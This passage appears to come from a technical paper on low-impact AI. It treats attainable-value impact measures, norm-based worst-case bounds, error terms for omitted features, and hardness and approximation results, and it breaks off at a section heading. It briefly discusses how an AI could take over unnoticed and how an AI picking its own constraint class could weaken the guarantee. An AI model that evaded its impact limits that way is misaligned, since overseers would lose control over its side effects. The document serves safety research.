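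In convex analysis, h_W is the gauge of the polar of W, an identity that *A dual algorithm for a class of augmented convex models* (2013) states as a lemma. The polar W° is the set of all x with w·x ≤ 1 for every w in W, and the gauge of a set D gives, for each x, the smallest λ ≥ 0 such that x lies in D scaled by λ (Friedlander, Macêdo and Pong, *Gauge optimization and duality*, 2013). The identity holds because w·x ≤ λ for every w in W exactly when x/λ lies in W°. A norm is a gauge that is finite everywhere, symmetric and zero only at the origin, so the norm balls treated earlier are special cases.

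The box [−1,1]^d again gives the ℓ1 distance, and the Euclidean ball again gives the Euclidean distance. The ℓ1 ball is the set of vectors whose absolute entries sum to at most 1. Its polar is the box, and it gives the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any one feature. In the corridor, where the furthest corner of L is (10, 0) and its nearest point in K is (5.5, 1), the results are as follows.

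| Allowed weights | Distance | Worst-case change | Weights that attain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry between −1 and 1 | ℓ1 | 5.5 | (1, −1) |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | ℓ2 | 4.61 | (0.98, −0.22) |
| Absolute entries add up to at most 1 | ℓ∞ | 4.5 | (1, 0) |

The choice makes little difference with two features but a large one with many. A shift of 1 in each of 100 features has ℓ1 length 100, Euclidean length 10 and ℓ∞ length 1. The box suits a designer who thinks somebody might care strongly about many features at once, while the ℓ1 ball limits the total size of the weights. A designer can also set a separate limit c_i on the size of each weight, which makes the distance Σ c_i|x_i|. Setting c_i to zero removes feature i from the distance.

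W doesn't have to be centred on zero. Suppose the designer is fairly sure that the right weights for the corridor are (1, 0) and allows any weights within Euclidean distance 0.1 of them. Unloading then lowers the attainable value of every allowed goal by 4.04 to 4.96. The formula still holds for such a set, but if W doesn't contain zero, the largest loss or the largest gain can be negative. Here the largest gain is −4.04.

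W must be convex, which is easy to miss when writing down a short list of goals. A guarantee for the goals on a list doesn't extend to mixtures of them, as the locked workshop example showed.

### Non-negative weights and error units

Designers often know whether more of a feature is good or bad. If nobody objects to pallets being unloaded or to a clear corridor, the weights in the corridor example range over [0,1]² instead of [−1,1]². Excluding goals with a negative weight on one of the two features reduces the largest loss from 5.5 to 4.5 and the largest gain from 1 to 0.18.

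When weights and feature totals are both non-negative, having less of a feature never increases the value. We can therefore add to K every non-negative vector whose coordinates are all at most those of some point in K, without changing any attainable value. The enlarged set is called downward closed.

Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, prove a theorem about such sets for a different purpose. They want to verify that the probabilities of several kinds of failure stay inside a safe region S whatever policy the agent follows. They have a set U that certainly contains all the possible failure probabilities, and they ask how far U extends beyond S. Both S and the yardstick for the answer are downward closed. The yardstick is a set E, which they call the error unit, and its support function h_E must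 be positive for all non-negative weights that add up to 1. The theorem is that, for every ε ≥ 0,

U lies inside S + εE exactly when (h_U(w) − h_S(w))/h_E(w) ≤ ε for all such w.

So if the largest of these ratios is positive, it is the smallest number of error units by which S must grow to contain U.

The proof needs one lemma, that comparing support functions at non-negative weights is enough to decide whether U lies inside a downward-closed set B. Suppose some point x of U lies outside B, and let q be the point of B nearest to x. No coordinate of q exceeds the same coordinate of x, since otherwise we could lower that coordinate of q, stay inside B and get closer to x. So x − q has no negative entries, and using it as the weight vector gives x a higher score than any point of B. The theorem follows by taking B = S + εE, whose support function is h_S + εh_E, and dividing by h_E.

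Dividing by h_E(w) has the same effect as allowing only non-negative weights with h_E(w) ≤ 1, so choosing an error unit is another way to choose W. Bao and colleagues compare three units: the non-negative part of the Euclidean ball, the unit cube, and the safe region itself.

In their worked example, there are two kinds of failure, and the safe region S requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/4. The set U is the rectangle with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3/4 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1/4. The support functions are

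h_U(w) = (3w₁ + w₂)/4 and h_S(w) = max(w₁, w₂)/4.

Since max(w₁, w₂) is at least w₁, the gap h_U − h_S is at most (2w₁ + w₂)/4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap is therefore at most √5/4 (about 0.559) times the Euclidean length of w, with equality at (2/3, 1/3). If w₁ + w₂ = 1, the gap is at most 1/2, with equality at (1, 0). Because 3w₁ + w₂ is at most 4 max(w₁, w₂), the gap is also at most 3 times h_S, with equality at (1/2, 1/2).

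| Weights | Gap | Gap in Euclidean units | Gap in unit squares | Gap in safe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 0.417 | 0.559 | 0.417 | 2.5 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.375 | 0.530 | 0.375 | 3 |

The worst direction for the same pair of sets is different in each unit. In all three, the point of U furthest from S is the corner (3/4, 1/4). To reach it, S must grow by √5/4 in Euclidean distance, by 1/2 in each coordinate, or by three times its own size, to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

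The proof doesn't rely on the coordinates being probabilities, so the theorem also applies to discounted feature totals. L, made downward closed, replaces U, and K replaces S. With K also serving as the error unit, the measure is the relative loss (h_L − h_K)/h_K. In the corridor, its largest value is 4.5/5.5, or 82%. The relative loss has a practical advantage over the box because it doesn't change when a feature is recorded in different units, such as metres instead of kilometres.

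It fails when an action makes a feature unattainable. Once the workshop is locked, the attainable value of the goal (1, 0) is zero, and the ratio has no finite value. Bao and colleagues rule this case out by assuming the safe region never requires a failure probability to be exactly zero. A designer of impact measures can't exclude total losses so easily, because they matter most.

### One feature for every state

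If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the weights are the rewards of the states, and every reward that depends only on the state is linear in the features. With a feature for each state-action pair, every reward function of the MDP would be linear.

With state features, the feature expectations are the discounted times that a policy spends in each state. Multiplied by 1 − γ, they sum to 1, and the achievable set becomes the state-marginal polytope that Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine study in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Every corner is again optimal for some reward, and the polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners.

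Testing the states one at a time is not enough. Eysenbach and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions and γ = 0.5. They reward each state-action pair in turn and find an optimal policy for each. None of these policies is optimal for a reward of 1 in either of two particular states. Single-state rewards can therefore miss a corner of the polytope and any loss from removing it. This matters for relative reachability, which in effect uses one auxiliary reward per state.

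In 2019, Turner and colleagues drew random auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 for each state. Total discounted time is always 1/(1 − γ), so adding a constant to every state's reward shifts all attainable values by the same amount. Rewards from 0 to 1 therefore produce the same changes as rewards from −1/2 to 1/2, and their worst-case change is half the ℓ1 Hausdorff distance between the two sets of state times.

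The corridor is either clear or blocked. If the robot waits, it can keep the corridor clear for all 10 units of discounted time. If it unloads, it can keep the corridor clear for at most 5.5 units, and the corridor is blocked for the other 4.5. The ℓ1 distance from (10, 0) to (5.5, 4.5) is 9, and half of that is 4.5, the same as the loss for the goal of keeping the corridor clear.

Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a related bound. He follows one policy from two different situations, takes half the ℓ1 distance between the resulting state times, and maximises over policies. No reward between 0 and 1 can change attainable value by more than this. The Hausdorff distance is never larger and may be smaller, because it matches each policy in one situation with the closest one in the other.

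### Reversible moves cost little under any state reward

A class that contains every state reward might seem to make every movement count as drastic. The mutual-reachability bound of Turner and colleagues (2020) shows otherwise. For states s and s′ that can reach each other with certainty within k steps, and any reward between 0 and 1, the bound is

|V*_R(s) − V*_R(s′)| ≤ (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

For the proof, suppose that s′ has the higher attainable value. Starting from s, the agent can walk to s′ and then act optimally. It collects at least 0 on the way and arrives after at most k steps, so V*_R(s) ≥ γ^k V*_R(s′). It follows that

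V*_R(s′) − V*_R(s) ≤ (1 − γ^k) V*_R(s′) ≤ (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ),

because no attainable value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). If s has the higher attainable value, the agent walks the other way.

The right-hand side equals 1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1), the value of k steps at full reward. The 2019 experiments used a default discount factor of 0.996, which gives a ceiling 1/(1 − γ) of 250. If the agent can undo a move within 10 steps, the change is at most about 9.8, or 4% of the ceiling. The bound rises to about 83 for 100 steps and about 245 for 1,000 steps, where it hardly restricts the change.

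No smaller bound holds in general. For example, suppose two rooms are k steps apart, with a reward of 1 in the second room and 0 everywhere else. An agent in the second room can stay there and collect 1/(1 − γ), while an agent in the first can collect at most γ^k/(1 − γ).

The requirement of certainty excluded the blocked corridor, but a small change to the proof removes it. Replace γ^k by reach(s, s′), the discounted reachability used in relative reachability. The same argument gives

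V*_R(s′) − V*_R(s) ≤ (1 − reach(s, s′))/(1 − γ).

From the blocked corridor, the reachability of the clear state is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The goal of keeping the corridor clear reaches this bound, since its value is 10 in the clear state and 5 in the blocked state.

For an irreversible action, the reachability is 0 and the bound rises to its maximum. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to keep the initial state reachable. The bound is therefore informative about walking around a room or moving a crate that the agent can move back, but not about using up fuel.

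### What missing features add to the bound

Suppose the true reward is not quite linear in the listed features:

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + e(s,a), with |e(s,a)| ≤ ε for every state and action.

The extra term changes the value of any policy by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). It therefore changes the highest value over all policies by at most the same amount. This applies once to the attainable value after the action and once to the attainable value after the no-op. If D is the worst-case change over the linear class and w belongs to that class, the change for the true reward is at most

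D + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Because of the division by 1 − γ, even small omissions can add a lot to the bound. With γ = 0.996, an error of 0.01 per step adds as much as 5. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.5 per step adds 250, which no change in value could exceed anyway.

The corridor shows how the pieces fit. Let the true reward be 1 for each step that begins with the corridor clear, minus 0.1 for each attempt to shift the pallet, because dragging it scratches the floor. The list of features has no entry for scratches. If the robot waits, it never has to drag anything and can still attain 10. Once the corridor is blocked, the value v of trying to clear it satisfies

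v = −0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × v),

so v = 4.5. Unloading therefore leads to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, and the true loss is 4.95. The listed features alone give 4.5. With ε = 0.1, the error term allows for up to 2 more, and the actual excess is 0.45.

A designer can tighten the error term by removing the constant part of the error, since a constant shifts both attainable values equally. The scratches contribute between −0.1 and 0 per step, which is −0.05 plus or minus 0.05, so ε = 0.05 is enough and the allowance drops to 1.

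Sometimes the guarantee needs the whole error term. In the hallway example, suppose the designer lists electric charge but forgets the special tool. With charge as the only feature, the agent can attain any rate from 0 to 4 per step whether or not the workshop is locked, so K and L are the same set and D is zero. If the true reward is 1 for each step of tool use, the forgotten part lies between 0 and 1, so ε = 1/2 after centring. With γ = 0.9, the error term is 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10. The true loss is also 10, because locking the workshop prevents the agent from using the tool, which it could otherwise have used forever.

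### Wide classes and narrow classes

Allowing more weights, or adding features while still allowing the old goals, can only raise the worst-case change, because the new class of rewards contains the old one. The guarantee becomes stronger, and the agent has fewer actions within any fixed limit.

Suppose a room contains 100 vases that an agent could leave intact forever, and γ = 0.996. In the extreme case, the class contains every state reward between 0 and 1. Breaking one vase then causes a loss of 249, because the class includes a reward for keeping that vase intact. Breaking all 100 causes the same loss. Krakovna and colleagues objected to a simple reachability penalty because it penalized both acts equally, and the worst case over all state rewards has the same defect.

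If the only feature is instead the fraction of vases still intact, with a weight between -1 and 1, the measure is about 2.5 for breaking one vase and 249 for breaking all of them. This is much closer to what most people would want. But if one vase is an heirloom and the true reward depends on it alone, breaking it lowers attainable value by 249, while the measure is still about 2.5. No class of reward functions avoids both errors without some knowledge of which vases matter.

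Restricting the weights carries the same risk. The loss from locking the workshop is max(0, w₁ − 2|w₂|). A designer who assumes that everyone values charge at least half as much as the tool will find no loss, and will miss the loss to anyone who wants only the tool. A wide set of weights is awkward in the corridor example, because part of the loss of 5.5 comes from a goal that penalises unloading pallets, which is the robot's job.

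In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) argue for describing the world by millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They reason that a powerful AI could hardly take over without disturbing some of them. But they leave out quantities tied too directly to whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity consumption.

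Their measure compares the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI, so a quantity that the AI barely affects adds little. With attainable value, a feature counts as soon as the agent loses the ability to influence it later, even if the agent never would have done so. A list of billions of features would therefore be far more restrictive with attainable value than with their measure. Naiff and Goel argue more generally that any action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the atomic level, most of them insignificant, so a useful measure has to depend on what people care about.

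One objection to the whole approach is that someone has to specify the class of rewards the guarantee covers. Turner and colleagues declined in 2019 to assume that designers can specify a reasonable set of feasible rewards. In 2020 they made the same point about robust optimisation, which chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across such a set. If designers could list everything that might matter, they would need an impact measure much less.

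Listing features still requires less of the designer than specifying a set of feasible rewards. With weights in a box centred on zero, the designer has to say that vases might matter, but not how much or whether intact vases are good or bad. This helps because people usually find it easier to name what they care about than to put numbers on it.

The guarantee still assumes that the chosen features capture the true reward. A designer who never thinks of the heirloom will leave it out of a list of features, just as they would leave it out of a list of rewards. The error term 2ε/(1 − γ) bounds the effect of the omission, but using it requires a bound on ε, and so some knowledge of the missing features. If the features are learned from data, the guarantee depends on what the data contain.

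Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI itself, or another superintelligence, select a class of utility functions likely to include those humans hold. They would then add a variety of others in case the class has gaps. If the AI being restricted makes the selection, the guarantee depends on that AI choosing a class that restricts it.

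## Proofs of how hard the exact distance is to compute

Computing the worst-case change in attainable value exactly requires finding the point of one achievable set that is farthest from the other set. A linear program can quickly compute the distance from any given point, even in a large MDP. Finding the farthest point is much harder, and several proofs suggest that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

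A yes-or-no problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A coNP-complete problem is among the hardest of those whose "no" answers have such proofs. If a problem is W[1]-hard in a parameter such as the number of features d, theorists expect the exponent of the input length in the running time to grow with d, which would make large inputs impractical even for moderate d.

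### The distance from one point

Suppose the agent could achieve the feature totals z after the no-op, and we want to know how close it can still get to z after taking action a in state s. If each weight may range from −1 to 1, the relevant distance is the ℓ1 distance. The following linear program computes it:

minimise t₁ + … + t_d subject to

−t_i ≤ z_i − φ_i(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) φ_i(s′,a′) ≤ t_i for every feature i,

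Σ_{a′} x(s′,a′) = P(s′ | s,a) + γ Σ_{s″,a″} P(s′ | s″,a″) x(s″,a″) for every state s′,

x(s′,a′) ≥ 0 for every state s′ and action a′.

The last two lines are the flow equations for an agent that has just taken action a, so x ranges over every occupancy measure the agent can still achieve. The line above them makes t_i at least as large as the mismatch in feature i. Solving the program doesn't require the corners of K. With 100 states, four actions and two features, it has 402 variables and 100 equations, which is small for modern solvers. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* uses the same program for a fixed number of steps, with x as a flow through a graph.

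For z = (10, 0) in the corridor, the program's solution after unloading is to shift the pallet and then leave the corridor clear, spending 5 units of discounted time on each. This gives the corner (5.5, 1) of K, at the same distance as before, 5.5.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to

maximise w·(z − φ(s,a)) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

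over weights w_i between −1 and 1 and numbers v(s′) that satisfy v(s′) ≥ w·φ(s′,a′) + γ Σ_{s″} P(s″ | s′,a′) v(s″) for every state and action. These constraints force v(s′) to be at least the attainable value of s′ under the weights w, and the maximisation pushes it down to that value wherever it matters. Solving the dual therefore finds the goal for which z beats everything in K by the most. In the corridor, that goal again has the weights (1, −1).

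König shows that this half of the problem stays easy for any norm whose unit ball is a polytope with a known list of corners or inequalities. For the Euclidean norm, a convex quadratic program gives the squared distance in polynomial time.

Khachiyan's ellipsoid method showed that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but its number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI removed that dependence in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* This strengthens the theory of the easy half of the problem but doesn't change the hard half.

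### Finding the farthest point

For a fixed z, the gap w·z − h_K(w) is concave in w, so any local maximum a solver finds is also a global maximum. If z can be any point of L, maximizing over z replaces w·z with h_L(w), which is convex, and the gap can then have many local maxima, as it does for the ball and the cube.

The problem is still easy given a list of all the corners of both sets. The farthest point is always a corner, so you can solve a linear program for each corner and take the largest answer. The two corridor triangles require six programs. König concludes that, with such lists, computing the Hausdorff distance between two polytopes takes polynomial time for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms in any number of dimensions.

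König proves that the problem is NP-hard for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms when at least one of the two polytopes is given as a list of inequalities.

The exact distance is hard to compute even when K is the single point 0, which happens when an action shuts the agent down at once and all features stay at zero. The ℓ1 distance is then the largest value of |z₁| + … + |z_d| over L. Once the sign of each z_i is fixed, the sum is linear and one linear program maximises it. But there are 2^d sign patterns, so trying them all takes 1,024 programs for ten features and more than 10^30 for a hundred. König's NP-hardness proof uses this pair of sets, a single point and a polytope described by inequalities.

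This case is manageable for small d, because the factor 2^d depends only on d and the rest is an ordinary linear program. But König proves that the general problem is W[1]-hard in d for the ℓ1 norm when both polytopes are given as inequalities. The proof starts from the problem of finding a clique of size k in a graph, meaning k vertices all joined to one another. König places a copy of the same pair of nearly identical polygons, one inside the other, in each of k planes, which gives two polytopes in 2k dimensions. In each plane, the gap between the polygons reaches its maximum ε only in directions that correspond to vertices of the graph, so a total gap of kε corresponds to choosing one vertex per plane. Extra inequalities rule out choices that repeat a vertex or include two vertices with no edge between them. The Hausdorff distance then equals kε exactly when the graph has a clique of size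 k.

König also cites a sharper bound for cliques, under which the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to k. That bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical problems need exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted the conjecture in October 2026, but the W[1]-hardness proof still stands because it does not use the conjecture. The refutation also brings no practical speed-up. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

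### What an MDP supplies

An MDP's flow equations describe its occupancy polytope in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, and a linear map takes that space to the d features. This description doesn't directly give the corners or the inequalities of the MDP's achievable sets.

Kellner (2015), in *Containment Problems for Projections of Polyhedra and Spectrahedra*, analyses sets in this form, which he calls projected polytopes. Deciding whether one of them contains another is coNP-complete. The proof uses an older result, stated in *Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes* (2014), that deciding whether a polytope described by inequalities lies inside one described by corners is coNP-complete. Adding a variable for each corner's share in a mixture turns any list of corners into a projected polytope, so deciding containment is at least as hard for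 projected polytopes.

Kellner's theorem doesn't depend on a norm. L lies inside K exactly when the directed distance from L to K is zero in any norm, so choosing a different norm ball of weights doesn't make the general problem easy. In particular, the theorem covers the ℓ∞ distance, a case König left partly open for sets given directly by corners or inequalities.

The difficulty comes only from the outer set, K. If the designer has a short list of inequalities for K in feature space, a planner can maximise the left side of each inequality over L and compare the result with the right side, using one planning query per inequality. But Kellner warns that eliminating the extra dimensions of a projected polytope can produce exponentially many inequalities.

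Listing corners has the same weakness, and *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) reports that all the exact algorithms its authors knew of for the Hausdorff distance relied on listing corners. A designer may not be able to estimate the list's length. *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* (2026) proves that even approximately counting corners is NP-hard for polytopes that are given by inequalities and whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates.

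These theorems are about polytopes in general, but an achievable set comes from a planning problem, and its special structure might have made the distance easier to compute.

### The proof for planning problems

Yang's menu paper proves that the checking problem, deciding whether a given menu's worst-case loss stays within ε, is coNP-complete. Its theorems concern layered planning graphs, which are deterministic MDPs with a fixed number of steps. Each edge leads from one layer of states to the next and contributes a vector of features. Most of the theorems use what Yang calls unit increments, where an edge adds 1 to a single feature or adds nothing. The checking problem remains coNP-complete even with unit increments and only two first actions.

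The proof starts from a standard coNP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a tautology. A DNF formula is a list of alternatives, each of which requires some variables to be true and others to be false. It is a tautology if every assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies at least one alternative.

Yang turns a formula with D variables into a graph with one feature per variable. After one first action, the agent picks an alternative and then passes through D stages, one for each variable. If the alternative fixes the variable, the agent has only one edge to follow. Otherwise it chooses between an edge that adds 1 to the feature, for "true", and an edge that adds nothing, for "false". The totals it can reach are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, written as strings of 0s and 1s. The other first action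 leads to the same D stages with no restrictions, so the agent can reach all 2^D assignments. (Both actions also lead to one extra outcome with a feature of its own, which makes no difference here.)

In the formula "x₁ or x₂", for example, the first alternative allows the totals (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second allows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The unrestricted action also allows (0, 0). Under the weights (−1, −1), (0, 0) is worth 0 and the best of the other totals is worth −1, so the agent loses 1 if it can take only the formula's action.

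The same thing happens with any missing assignment. If each variable's feature has weight 1 when the missing assignment makes the variable true and −1 when it makes it false, that assignment scores at least 1 more than every other outcome. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 if the formula is a tautology and at least 1 if it isn't. A graph for 50 variables needs only a modest number of edges but contains more than 10^15 assignments, and the loss changes if even one is missing.

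The result also applies directly to impact measures. If the unrestricted action is the no-op and the formula's action is the one under evaluation, then K lies inside L, and the loss is the Hausdorff distance between them. To add discounting, we divide the features at step t by γ^t, which cancels the discount. After the last step, the agent stays in a final state with zero features. Deciding whether the worst-case change of a single action stays within a limit is therefore coNP-hard in discounted MDPs too.

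The jump from 0 to 1 also rules out some approximations. A polynomial-time method that always came within any fixed factor of the true change would return 0 for tautologies and a positive number for all other formulas, so it would solve a coNP-complete problem. So would a method with an additive error below 1/2. This argument does not rule out methods with larger additive errors, which a designer may tolerate when attainable values are in the hundreds.

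### Finding a smallest set of actions

A designer may also want the smallest set of first actions that keeps the loss within ε. Yang proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems in this level involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible challenge. Here the choice is a set of actions and the challenge is a weight vector.

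The proof uses formulas with two groups of variables, x and y. The problem is to decide whether some setting of x makes the formula true for every y. Each variable in x has two actions, one that reaches all the assignments in which the variable is true and one that reaches all those in which it is false. Because of the extra outcomes, the designer must now keep at least one action from each pair, and the limit on the size of the set allows only one. Together, the kept actions reach every assignment except those with one particular setting of x. The formula's own action must reach the rest, which it does only if the formula is true for that setting of x and every y.

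If the size of the set is fixed in advance, say at three actions, the number of candidate sets is polynomial. The problem is then coNP-complete, like checking a single set.

### Few features

The reduction uses a new feature for every variable, but a designer may list only two or three features. Yang's results for few features are more encouraging for checking than for choosing.

| Features | Checking a set of actions | Finding a smallest set |
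|---|---|---|
| Any number, unit increments | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Fixed number, two or more, unit increments | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One, any rational increments | Polynomial | Polynomial |

With a single feature, every achievable set is an interval. The worst-case change is the larger of the difference between the two upper ends and the difference between the two lower ends. Four planning queries are enough to find it, with or without random transitions.

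With d features and unit increments, each total after H steps is a list of d whole numbers between 0 and H, so there are at most (H + 1)^d totals. An algorithm can work backwards from the last layer, record which totals each state can reach, and solve the point-to-set linear program for each total reachable from the start. For 50 steps, the limit is 2,601 programs with two features and about 10^17 with ten. The running time is polynomial for each fixed d, but the exponent is d.

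Choosing the actions remains hard because the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest subsets that together contain every element of a collection, is a special case of it. Yang assigns each element a point on a parabola. Each point is a corner of the hull, so losing any one of them lowers the attainable value by at least 1 for some linear reward function. If each action reaches the points of one subset, a smallest adequate set of actions is a smallest cover.

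Without unit increments, even two features can produce a very large number of corners, as work on shortest paths shows. In one such problem, each edge of a graph has two costs, c and d, and the goal is to find the path with the lowest combined cost c + λd. The cheapest path changes as λ changes, and each path that is cheapest over some range of λ corresponds to a corner of the set of cost totals. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) traces the first proof to Carstensen, who built graphs with n nodes and n^Ω(log n) such paths. The exponent grows at least in proportion to log n, so the number of paths outgrows every fixed power of n. When n is 1,024, for example, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30. Gusfield proved a nearly matching upper bound. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, show that the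 same growth occurs even if no two edges of the graph cross, which refuted a conjecture by Nikolova.

Etessami and colleagues turn these graphs into MDPs with two target states, red and blue. At each node the agent picks an outgoing edge. It moves along the edge with probability 1/2 and has a small chance of falling into red or blue instead. The chance of red is higher when the edge's first cost is lower, and the chance of blue depends on the second cost in the same way. These chances double from layer to layer to offset the probability of reaching each layer, which halves. The total probability of ending in red is then a constant minus a multiple of the path's first cost, and likewise for blue and the second cost. Every corner from the shortest-path problem therefore reappears in the achievable set, so an MDP with n states and two features can have n^Ω(log n) corners.

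This rules out listing all the corners in polynomial time, but it doesn't prove that finding the farthest one is hard. For example, the cube of all vectors with entries between 0 and 1 has 2^d corners, yet its farthest point from the origin is (1, …, 1). Yang's theorems do not settle the complexity of checking when there are two features with arbitrary increments.

Random transitions can also make recording every total take exponential time. In an example from Yang with one feature, an agent moves to one of m states, reaching state i with probability 2^(i−1)/(2^m − 1). There it chooses between a feature value of 0 and a feature value of 1. With m = 3, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the eight deterministic policies produce the totals 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. In general there are 2^m distinct totals after two steps. The distance is still easy to compute here because all the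 totals lie on one interval, which has only two corners.

### Proving a violation and proving safety

To prove that an action lowers attainable value by more than the limit ε, it is enough to supply a deterministic policy that starts with the no-op and whose feature totals lie further than ε from K. Anyone can check the proof by solving one linear equation per state to compute the totals, then running the point-to-set linear program to find their distance from K. Yang shows that such a policy exists whenever the loss exceeds ε, whether or not transitions are random. For a gain in attainable value, the policy starts with the action and the program measures the distance to L.

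A weight vector also works as a proof. In the corridor, the weights (1, −1) and two planning queries, one after waiting and one after unloading, show that unloading a pallet violates a limit of 5. The dual program finds such a vector from the policy's totals, so the two kinds of proof are interchangeable.

A proof of safety has to cover every policy and every weight vector. In the DNF construction, it would have to establish that none of the 2^D assignments is missing. If every safe action had a short proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A designer may therefore have no short way to show that a safe action is safe, even though an auditor who finds a harmful goal can always demonstrate the harm.

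Many safe actions do have short proofs of safety. Suppose a polytope T with few corners and sides contains L, and every corner of T is within ε of K. One planning query per side confirms that T contains L, and one linear program per corner confirms that the corner is within ε of K. Because distance to K is convex, every point of T, and therefore of L, is also within ε of K. For the corridor, L is itself a triangle, so three planning queries and three linear programs prove that no goal in the box loses more than 5.5. Swapping K and L in the same check bounds the gains.

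## Algorithms that bound the distance by repeated planning

An ordinary planner can find the attainable value for one weight vector even in an MDP with millions of states. Running it on several weight vectors gives a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case change in attainable value. The hardness proofs still apply, so closing the gap between the bounds takes an impractical amount of computation in some problems. In most problems, the amount of computation depends on how well one chooses the weight vectors.

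### What a planning query returns

A planning query for K with weight vector w returns the attainable value h_K(w) and a policy that achieves it. Evaluating this policy on each feature gives a vector of totals z, which is a point in K. No point in K scores more than h_K(w) under w, so K lies in the half-space of all x with w·x ≤ h_K(w).

After several queries, the convex hull of the returned points is an inner set K_in, and the points that satisfy all the inequalities form an outer set K_out:

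K_in ⊆ K ⊆ K_out.

Queries for L, where the agent starts with the no-op, give L_in and L_out in the same way. Known limits on the features shrink the outer sets without further queries. For example, if every feature lies between 0 and 1, every discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

Planners for large MDPs often use value iteration, which recomputes each state's value from the values of its successors until the numbers barely change. If it stops slightly below the true value, the half-space cuts off some achievable points. With discounting, if the last round changed no value by more than δ, every value is within γδ/(1 − γ) of the truth, so adding this amount to the reported value keeps all achievable points. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.996, the correction is about 0.00025.

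Without discounting, a small change in the last round does not guarantee a small error. RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026* announces tools by Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk that soundly approximate solutions to problems with several objectives from above and below.

### The sandwich bound

Write D(X, Y) for the directed distance from X to Y, the maximum over x in X of dist(x, Y). Then D(K, L) is the largest gain in attainable value and D(L, K) is the largest loss. The inner and outer sets bound the gain as follows:

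D(K_in, L_out) ≤ D(K, L) ≤ D(K_out, L_in).

To prove this, note that adding points to X can only raise D(X, Y), since the maximum then covers more points. Adding points to Y can only lower it, since the nearest point of Y can only get closer. Going from D(K_in, L_out) to D(K, L) enlarges X and shrinks Y, so the distance cannot fall. The same is true going from D(K, L) to D(K_out, L_in). Exchanging K and L gives the bounds on the largest loss:

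D(L_in, K_out) ≤ D(L, K) ≤ D(L_out, K_in).

Only the upper bound can show that an action is safe. If the lower bound exceeds the limit, the action violates it. But a small lower bound may just mean that the algorithm has not queried the goal that the action harms most.

The lower bound takes little computation, since it requires one small linear program for each point the queries returned. The upper bound requires listing the corners of an outer set and finding the distance from each corner to an inner set. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features d.

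The locked workshop illustrates the bounds. L is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), and K is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 4). Suppose a designer knows only that feature totals cannot be negative, and queries both sets at the four corners of the weight box [−1,1]². Every query returns the store (0, 0) or the charging room (0, 4), so both inner sets are the segment between these points, and both outer sets are the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4).

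The lower bound on the loss is 0, because L_in lies inside K_out. The upper bound is 2, the ℓ1 distance from (2, 2) to the segment. The answers for these four goals therefore don't rule out a loss of up to 2, even though none of the four loses anything.

The corner (2, 2) can also be used to choose the next query. Its nearest point in K_in is (0, 2), so the weight vector (1, 0) points from K_in towards it. With these weights, planning over L returns the workshop, with a value of 1, and planning over K returns a value of 0. K_out shrinks to the segment, and L_out now has corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 4). Since (1, 2) is in L_in and lies at distance 1 from K_out, the lower bound rises to 1. No corner of L_out is further than 1 from K_in, so the upper bound falls to 1. The bounds are now equal, so the loss is exactly 1, found with ten planning queries, five for each set.

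### A grid of weight vectors

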